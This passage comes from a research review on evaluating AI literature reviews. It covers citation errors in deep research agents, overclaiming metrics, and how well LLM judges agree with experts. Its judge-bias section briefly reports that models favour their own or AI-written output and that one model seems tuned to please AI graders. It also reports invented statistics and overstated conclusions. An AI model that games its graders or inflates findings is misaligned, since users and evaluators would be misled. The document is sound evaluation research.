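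An accurate quotation can still misrepresent the article it comes from. The tools had to classify each article as either discussing the Spanish plume in depth or only mentioning it. Of the 84 articles that only mentioned it, Claude classified 40% as discussing it in depth, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A review based on these classifications would make the subject look much better studied than it is.

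Amani and colleagues found that a notable share of claims drew on pages that the product had retrieved but not cited. These claims may be true, but the reader can't trace them to their source.

How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers to news questions and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

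### Where do the mistakes start?

A deep research system often consists of several agents, each with its own task. Searchers find pages and extract or summarise passages, researchers turn these into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported sentences back through these stages in three open-source systems. They distinguish four kinds of mistake:

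- Hallucination: the orchestrator writes that trees cut air-conditioning bills, but none of its notes contain this.
- Reliance on uncited input: a note contains the claim, but without a source.
- Uncited output: the note has a source, but the orchestrator leaves it out.
- Insufficient citations: the claim needs two sources, and the orchestrator keeps only one.

To find the origin of a mistake, the method compares a sentence in the report with everything the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator made one of these mistakes, the search ends there. Otherwise, the method repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches the original web page. The table shows the results on 20 questions.

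| System | Citation recall | Mistakes from the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most unsupported sentences matched what the system had read, but their citations were missing or incomplete. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, which often attached invented statistics to real sources.

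The search may attribute too many errors to the orchestrator. If a researcher agent invented a finding and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the search would stop at the orchestrator and miss the invention. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. An automated judge made all these decisions, and its labels matched the human labels for 76% of 50 sentences.

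Agents that worked on one document at a time had error rates of 0.9% to 14.9%, while the AI-Q searcher that summarised several pages together made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the AI-Q orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. These gains are similar in size to the margins of error, so they need a larger test.

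### Sources that the checker can't open

Many journal articles are behind paywalls, and programs can't read some of the free ones. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but Al Kalbani and colleagues found that its website blocked all of Claude Code's requests. The journal *Weather* provides articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a program can't search their text. An automated checker would probably have the same problems.

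Suppose a text has 100 citations, and a checker can open 80 of the sources and finds that 60 support their claims. The support rate is 75% if the 20 unopened sources are left out and 60% if they count as failures. If all 20 supported their claims, it would be 80%. Evaluators should therefore report the sources they couldn't open as a separate group.

In the study by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links opened, but its sources supported fewer than half of its claims, so blocked pages can't explain the low scores for factual support. However, a working link can lead to a page that shows only the abstract. A checker who sees only that page will find no support for a claim that depends on a figure in the results section, even though the full article contains the figure. Similarly, Goo and colleagues found that giving verifiers only the beginning of a passage raised the apparent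 rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

Hirsch and colleagues check claims against a log of what the system retrieved, which avoids reopening the pages. This shows whether the system reported its material correctly, but not whether that material was complete. For example, an abstract might report that street trees cool the air by two degrees, while the results section adds that this was true only on windless days. A model that had retrieved only the abstract could leave out the condition, and its claim would still match the log. Someone has to read the full article to judge the claim properly.

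### When the source is wrong

A claim can be false even when the cited source fully supports it. One of the reviews that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested described the Spanish plume as a layer of warm, moist air. Several of the 102 articles describe it the same way, so a citation to any of them would support the sentence. But in the original definition, from 1968, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. It took an expert to notice that the review had repeated a mistake from the literature.

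## Does a literature review claim more than its sources allow?

A review overclaims if its conclusion is stronger or broader than its sources together support, even if every citation is accurate. In an October 2026 test of seven systems that search the web and write reports, between 23% and 93% of the main conclusions were overstated, depending on the system and the questions. Much less is known about the opposite fault, a review so cautious that it concludes nothing.

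### Five studies that disagree

Suppose five studies measured how street trees affect afternoon air temperature.

| Study | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A dry city | 2 degrees cooler |
| B | Another dry city | 1.5 degrees cooler |
| C | A coastal city | 1 degree cooler, but only on windless days |
| D | A humid city | No difference |
| E | Narrow streets in an old town | Slightly warmer |

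A chat model then writes this review:

> Trees cooled the air by 2 degrees in one dry city (A) and by 1.5 degrees in another (B). They also cooled the air on the coast (C). Researchers have since taken measurements in a humid city (D) and in narrow streets (E). Street trees are therefore a reliable way to cool cities (A, B).

The first three sentences match their sources, but the last claims more than the five studies support. They found that trees cooled two dry cities and, on windless days, a coastal one, but not a humid city or narrow streets. The last sentence leaves out the results of D and E, and the review never mentions the wind. A reader who checks that sentence against A and B may well accept it, because trees did cool both cities.

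Counting the studies for and against wouldn't help much either. Three of the five found cooling, but a city planner needs to know where they found it.

### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

Singha Roy and colleagues call this fault "smoothing". A claim is smoothed if it is a conclusion from aggregated evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole claim is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants. Their measure, SmoothScore, has five steps.

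1. Extract the conclusions. A program copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges and limits.
2. Search the cited documents. For each conclusion, one agent looks through the full text of every cited document for support. Another looks for findings that contradict or limit the conclusion.
3. List the aspects. These are the topics on which the documents bear on the conclusion, such as climate or street width in the tree example.
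4. Group the evidence by aspect, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. Grade the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
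| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

"Street trees are a reliable way to cool cities" would probably score 4, and "Street trees cooled two dry cities" would score 1. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four steps, and GPT-5 does the grading.

### Results for seven systems

The test used 125 questions from four benchmarks, all of which require synthesizing many sources. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or worse. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search.

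| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 31.7% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 44.7% | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 92.0% |

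Most of these conclusions scored 3, so their main direction was sound. On ResearcherBench, 3.2% of Luna's conclusions and 3.6% of Opus's received the more severe scores of 4 or 5, compared with 35.3% of Gemini's. So although Opus overclaimed more often than Luna, it seldom did so severely.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns of overclaiming. A system may combine separate findings into a claim that no study tested, drop the conditions under which a result held, or use wording such as "definitively proves". For example, Sonnet 5 concluded that models trained by reward can generalise to new tasks, while models trained on worked examples tend to memorise them. But its sources included direct evidence that models trained on examples can also generalise, and sometimes do better. The conclusion scored 4.

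The wording of the question matters too. If a user asks which of two methods is more promising, the system may pick one and leave out whatever favours the other.

Gemini also cited more documents than Luna on ResearcherBench (39 per report against 9), so the program had more text to search for objections. But when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those with more sources scored about the same as those with fewer. The number of sources alone therefore doesn't seem to explain Gemini's result.

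### Does it help to read the sources?

On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%). For the others it relied on search snippets, typically 585 characters long, which are unlikely to include a study's limitations. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, but Anthropic's search tool encrypts its results, so the researchers couldn't see how much text Sonnet received from the search results alone.

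Opening the cited pages does not by itself prevent overclaiming. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited but overclaimed more often than Opus, which opened 1%. However, QUEST receives only extracts that another model selects to suit QUEST's stated goal, and these may leave out objections.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested the effect of reading by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited for 61 of the questions and having them write new reports without web search. In some runs, the researchers also told the models to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or worse.

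| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the instructions with the documents more than halved the rate for both models. Some of this drop may come from the models simply avoiding the patterns that SmoothScore penalises, since the instructions warn against them. This can't explain the whole drop, because the same instructions did much less without the documents.

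### How reliable is the score?

Two of the study's authors graded 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them, Annotator 1, almost as often (56% and 93%). However, Annotator 1 gave a score of 3 or worse to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that way, so more than a third of those GPT-5 scores are open to dispute.

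Other judges gave much higher scores to the same conclusions:

| Average score from | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four judges ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking looks fairly secure. The percentages are much less secure, because a stricter judge would put far more conclusions at 3 or worse. The gap between Luna and Gemini was wider in GPT-5's ratings than in Annotator 1's, and wider still in those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 favoured Luna because both are OpenAI models.

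The human check covers the grading but not the search for evidence. To test the search indirectly, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the evidence the search had collected. On a separate, expert-written rubric, scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, at least as much as when the models had the full documents. These gains suggest that the evidence was useful, but they don't show how often the search missed or misread a qualification.

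A more basic limit is that SmoothScore uses only the documents that the report cites. If the review of street trees had cited only A, B and C, the program would have had no evidence about the humid city or the narrow streets, and the conclusion would have scored better. A system can therefore improve its score by finding fewer relevant studies. This is a real concern because Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 17% of the studies in the expert reviews in the July 2026 medical test described earlier. Someone has to search for the missing literature separately.

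### Counting contradictions

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure. It splits a text into single claims and, for each claim, labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The paper reports two scores, the share of claims in conflict and the average share of contradicting sources, excluding irrelevant ones.

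The review of street trees makes about six claims: three results, two statements that measurements took place, and the conclusion. The sources conflict only on the conclusion, which A, B and C support and D and E go against.

> share of claims in conflict = 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17
>
> average share of contradicting sources = (2/5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

Both scores look good because the accurate claims outweigh the bad one, which is the one readers will remember. SmoothScore avoids this by grading only the main conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues add that a claim can overreach even if no source contradicts it. A and B support "Street trees cool every dry city" and no source contradicts it, but evidence from two cities can't establish a claim about every dry city.

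ConflictScore is easy to interpret. It also gives a text a better score for mentioning disagreement, because a source counts as support if it backs any part of a claim. On 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, 51.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were in conflict. Two prompts asking for balance lowered this only to 50.4% and 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the stronger of the two prompts raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

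### Overclaiming in summaries of one study

Models can overstate a finding even when they have only one source and nothing to reconcile. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A result about the participants becomes a statement about a whole category of people or things.
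- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense, so "was associated" becomes "is associated".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

When simply asked to summarize a medical abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made at least one such change in 14% of its summaries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22%, ChatGPT-4.5 in 26%, DeepSeek in 29%, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Llama 3.3 70B in 71%. For full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those experts wrote for a medical journal's digest.

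This measure is sensitive and counts some harmless edits as faults. For example, changing "was" to "is" may not mislead anyone. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) points out that the risk with unquantified statements depends partly on how different audiences interpret them.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in certainty instead of scope. A judge model compared each claim in 500 academic abstracts with its counterpart in a summary or other rewritten version. Five small or mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, made 11% to 23% of the claims more certain. Increases in certainty were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. People find such comparisons difficult and agreed only weakly with one another on single sentences. No one has yet validated the judge on whole abstracts.

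| Study | What counts as overclaiming | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Singha Roy and colleagues | A report's main conclusion needs revision in light of its cited documents | 23–93% of main conclusions |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | A summary makes a broader type of claim than the abstract | 14–71% of summaries |
| Belem and colleagues | A claim sounds more certain than in the original | 11–23% of claims |

The percentages have different denominators, so a rate of 15% per claim and one of 48% per summary could describe the same model. If each claim has a 15% chance of becoming too strong and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary of four claims contains at least one that is too strong is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

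The studies' results for Claude also differ. Its summaries were the closest to the originals in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided ratio of increases to decreases in the later study. The studies tested different models and used different measures, so they provide little basis for recommending one company's products for careful summaries.

The studies also disagree on the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0 than at 1.

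Asking a model for accuracy in general terms can make it less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the rate of overclaiming rose from 48% to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, although it fell from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Belem and colleagues added to two general instructions an explicit one to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed it. An average shift of zero can therefore occur even when many sentences contain errors.

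### When the evidence itself is weak

A summary can accurately report a study that is itself unreliable. *RIGOURATE* (2026) is a system for scoring overstatement in papers, based on the observation that authors often state claims more strongly than their evidence warrants. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) reports that 22 models were more susceptible than human experts to spin in medical abstracts, and that some of this spin ended up in the models' plain-language summaries. The models could generally recognise spin, and suitable prompts reduced its effect on them.

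Researchers can test whether a model weighs evidence properly by comparing its conclusions with those of expert reviews. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The models were given the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment's effect was higher, lower, no different, uncertain or impossible to judge from the data. DeepSeek-V3 matched the experts 62.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 60.4%. Across the models, accuracy was lowest when the right answer was "uncertain", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Asking them to grade the quality of the evidence first did not solve the problem.

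DeepSeek-V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the experts' answer, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. The comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek-V3 also decided what each study pointed to. For many of the studies, the models saw only the abstract, where the flaws that made the experts cautious may not have appeared. All 24 models are now old, but the design avoids a weakness of SmoothScore. The experts chose the studies, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out inconvenient ones.

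### Reviews that conclude nothing

In the five studies of street trees, trees helped in both dry cities. A model could avoid overclaiming by writing only that the evidence is mixed and that more research is necessary. That would be true but not useful, because it leaves out this pattern.

SmoothScore would probably give that sentence a 1, since nothing in the evidence contradicts it. The judge's instructions also exclude coverage, so a review doesn't lose points for leaving findings out. If a report reaches no conclusions, there is nothing to grade.

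One of the study's examples of improvement shows the risk. Asked how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, Luna originally recommended protecting important parts of the model flexibly instead of freezing them. That scored 4 because freezing also works. With documents and instructions, Luna recommended protection and listed both freezing and flexible methods, and the score improved to 1. The new answer is more accurate, but readers no longer learn which method to prefer. With documents and instructions, the number of conclusions also fell, from 416 to 378 for Luna and from 407 to 367 for Sonnet 5, even though the reports were longer.

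In the Spanish plume test, the same texts overstated agreement in the literature and offered little insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues had told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and one expert found all three tools unusually confident about where the literature agrees. The experts rated every text lower for insight than for accuracy. The second expert gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretation.

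Counting hedges such as "may" and "suggests" is a poor way to measure caution. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), claims are generally weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, so hedging that is normal in one field would be excessive in another. Models also hedge in the wrong places. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on factual questions and found that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40% of unhedged answers. Three quarters of all the wrong answers had no hedge.

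A fairer test would penalise a review for claiming less than its sources allow, as well as for claiming more. Peters and Chin-Yee found that 2% to 5% of the newer models' summaries were narrower than the original when the prompt was simple. They could measure this because they had the original abstract for comparison. A review of many studies has no such original, so an expert would first have to write the strongest conclusion that the studies allow. For the five tree studies, a review would then lose marks for concluding either "Trees cool cities", which claims too much, or "The evidence is mixed", which claims too little.

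## Can a language model replace an expert as grader?

A language model can replace an expert grader only for the kinds of text and the criteria on which evaluators have checked its grades against experts' grades. In some tests that used only AI-written texts, language models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another. In a large test that also included human-written texts, the experts ranked the human texts first, but the model ranked them near the bottom.

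### How an LLM judge works

Evaluators use LLM judges mainly because expert time is scarce. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) required thousands of comparisons between AI-generated research ideas. Human graders would have needed advanced degrees and a working knowledge of the literature on language models, and it wasn't realistic to get that many judgments from such people.

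A judge either scores one text or chooses between two. To score a text, the model receives it along with a rubric. In the writing tool that Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe, the model picks a level for each criterion, and the program combines the levels:

> overall score = sum of (weight × level) ÷ number of levels

The weights add up to 100. If four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, its score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) ÷ 5 = 56. The scale nominally starts at 0, but because the lowest level is 1, the worst text scores 20 on a rubric with five levels and 33 on one with three.

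Many model judges also explain their scores. Bai and colleagues warn that these explanations can be plausible justifications produced afterwards that don't reflect how the model reached the score. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

When comparing two texts, the judge picks the better one or calls a tie. People find this easier to do consistently than giving absolute scores, but the result doesn't show whether the better text is any good.

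### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such comparisons into one ranking. A win raises a system's rating and a loss lowers it, and a surprising result has a larger effect. The gap between two ratings implies how often one system should beat the other:

> chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A system with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Only the gap between ratings matters, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself, and ratings from separate tests are not comparable.

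### The same reviews, graded by experts and by a model

*LitReview Arena*, from August 2026, uses ratings of this kind. Zhao and colleagues took topics from a pool of more than 3,000 well-cited survey articles on AI and collected literature reviews on them from human authors and nine AI systems. They recruited 105 experts who had written papers on AI and matched them to topics they knew. An expert saw two reviews side by side, in random order and without the authors' names, and could look up the cited papers. Each comparison covered five questions:

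- Literature coverage: which review cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
- Claim support: which one backs its key claims more reliably with relevant citations?
- Paper structure: which one better organises earlier work into categories or comparisons?
- Research suggestions: which one more clearly identifies important gaps that are not obvious?
- Overall utility: which one would a researcher prefer as a starting point?

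For each question, the expert could choose either review, call a tie or reject both. Zhao and colleagues collected about 3,000 of these judgments. They then had a language model, Qwen3-235B, judge a sample of 500 pairs. The table shows the ratings for overall utility.

| Author | Experts' rating | LLM judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
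| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human reviews first on all five questions, while the judge ranked them eighth out of ten.

The order of the ratings is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The experts' ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human review 22% of the time and that every other system would do much worse. Yet the AI systems together won 208 of their 904 decisive matches against human reviews (23%), so unless GPT-5.2 played most of those matches, the ratings exaggerate the gaps. The judge's ratings imply that a human review would beat one by GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 matches, but 500 pairs are far too few to establish such a rate. When one side wins nearly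 every match, the gap between ratings can grow almost without limit.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge's ranking matches the experts' moderately well on literature coverage but poorly on the other questions. They base this on the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The second column of correlations in the table below is calculated from the published ratings without the human reviews.

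| Question | Correlation, as reported | Correlation, AI systems only | Judge matched an expert | Experts matched each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.55 | 0.78 | 59% | 83% |
| Claim support | 0.44 | 0.87 | 55% | 56% |
| Paper structure | 0.47 | 0.98 | 60% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.97 | 62% | 56% |
| Overall utility | 0.47 | 0.97 | 61% | 86% |

Without the human reviews, the judge's ranking is almost the same as the experts'. Most of the disagreement is therefore about where the human reviews belong, not about which AI system is better. Coverage also stops being the judge's best question and becomes its worst. (With the human reviews included, the published ratings give correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. These differ from the reported ones, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues used only the experts' votes on the 500 pairs.)

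The judge was much less reliable on single pairs. It matched an expert's verdict on overall utility 61% of the time, while experts matched each other 86% of the time. But on claim support and research suggestions, the experts matched each other only 56% of the time, and the judge did about as well or better. The judge's figures are not exactly comparable with the experts', because the judge got half a point whenever the expert had called a tie or rejected both reviews. Still, they show that a judge can rank systems well while often being wrong about individual texts, because some of its mistakes cancel out over hundreds of pairs, which doesn't help a researcher who wants a grade for one outline.

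The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the experts had received examples and warnings, such as not to give too much weight to fluent writing, while the judge's short prompt contained none.

Newer judges did better with the short prompt. On overall utility, GPT-5.4's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.81. But GPT-5.4 reached only 0.37 on claim support. A judge can also be seriously biased and still correlate highly with the experts. If it moved the human reviews from first place to sixth and kept everything else in the experts' order, the correlation would still be 0.82.

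Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges examples of similar pairs with the experts' votes, as well as research gaps taken from human reviews. The correlation for overall utility rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation to only 0.63. This remedy is effective and easy to apply, but the judges may partly have learned to favour reviews that look human. That alone would bring their rankings much closer to the experts', even if they became no better at assessing structure.

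### Two studies in favour of LLM judges

In *IdeaScientist* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues had two experts score 50 research proposals written by nine AI systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The three best LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the experts' scores, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such judges are a reasonable proxy for experts.

This comparison slightly favours the judges, because it is easier to agree with an average than with one person. Averaging cancels some of each expert's errors. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the correlation with their average would be:

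> 0.56 ÷ √((1 + 0.56) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.63

The best judges are a little below this, although with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be due to chance.

Artiles and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a grader on ten pairs of research reports written by an AI system. They recruited 50 people online, all with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI, and five of them judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

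A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the better report, two experts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because either may be wrong. A judge that always chose the better report would match an expert 70% of the time. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as possible. But with only ten pairs, the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may have been no better than a typical expert.

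### Why do the findings differ?

In both studies, AI systems wrote every text. A judge that overrates all AI writing by the same amount can still rank these texts correctly.

Suppose a researcher's outline deserves 4 out of 5, and two chat models' outlines deserve 3.5 and 3. If the judge adds 1.5 points to anything an AI wrote, the scores become 4, 5 and 4.5. The two AI outlines are still in the right order, but the researcher's outline, the best of the three, is now last.

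The AI reviewers in the study by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues also favoured AI proposals, although the human reviewers did not. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

But a judge can also fail when every text comes from an AI. The systems in *LitReview Arena* ranged from very good to very poor, so ranking them is much easier than choosing between texts by the same model.

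### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this harder task in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field graded the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them graded the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

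At first, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

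The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Most of the other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did about as well as guessing. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so the test provides little evidence about which model is the best judge. However, all of the models did worse than the researchers on pairs where people had a clear preference.

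Part of the problem in *TASTE* was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the rubric told graders not to focus on. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. The same tendency might be useful in a judge that checks whether a text keeps to its research aims.

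### Common biases

**Length.** Ordinary judges often favoured longer text in *ReportLogic*, so padding an outline with repetition might raise its mark.

Polished writing can hide weak ideas. In a blinded expert review reported in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals trailed human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. A judge that rewards presentation would therefore miss the main weakness the experts found. Adding a second judge may not reveal the problem. In *LitReview Arena*, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on 74% to 78% of pairs, depending on the question, but Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts on only 55% to 62%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models favor fluent, well-formatted text.

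A model's verdict on two texts can depend on which comes first. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model assigned to its choice changed by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it comes first but 35% when it comes second, so the order alone reverses the verdict. Averaging the two gives 47.5%, which removes the advantage of coming first but leaves the verdict close to a coin flip. The models with the largest shifts also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

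**The judge's own model family.** A model acting as judge may favour texts by related models. Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing a judge's scores for its own family with other judges' scores for the same proposals. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude Opus 4.8. *LitReview Arena* used a Qwen model as judge. On all five questions, the judge ranked the two Qwen systems at least as high among the AI systems as the experts did. This is consistent with a family bias, but two systems are too few to prove it.

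**Severity.** Judges can also be consistently generous or harsh. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks, the higher honour. These are the median scores out of 10:

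| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

A score of 6 from Gemini is typical of a rejected paper, while the same score from GPT-5.4 or Claude is typical of an accepted one. Correlation would not show this difference, because it stays the same if a judge adds two points to every score.

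All three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The human reviewers did both, but they had two advantages. Their scores influenced the conference's decisions, and each human score in the table averages several reviewers' scores, whereas each model wrote only one review per paper.

Developers can make these biases worse by training models to score well with an LLM judge. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but a model that learns its judge's weaknesses can score higher without writing any better.

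### How far can one trust the experts?

Human grades are also an imperfect standard, partly because panels are often small. Liu and colleagues relied on two experts. Each preferred choice in *TASTE* came from a single researcher, although Baig and colleagues checked these choices against other researchers' scores.

Experts also disagree, sometimes because they value different things and sometimes because they make mistakes. In the discussions for *TASTE*, some researchers had different views on whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. They had 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals, or six minutes each, including comments. Tired graders probably make more mistakes, so evaluators should limit session length and vary the order of the texts. Otherwise, graders may judge the last text in each session too harshly or carelessly.

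Blinding can also fail. Zhao and colleagues hid the authors' names but do not report whether the experts could still tell which reviews were human. If the experts could tell and trusted human authors more, their judgments would overstate the gap between the human and AI reviews. Their preference for the human reviews varied by question, though, and GPT-5.2 came close on claim support. Asking graders to guess the author of each text would show whether the blinding worked.

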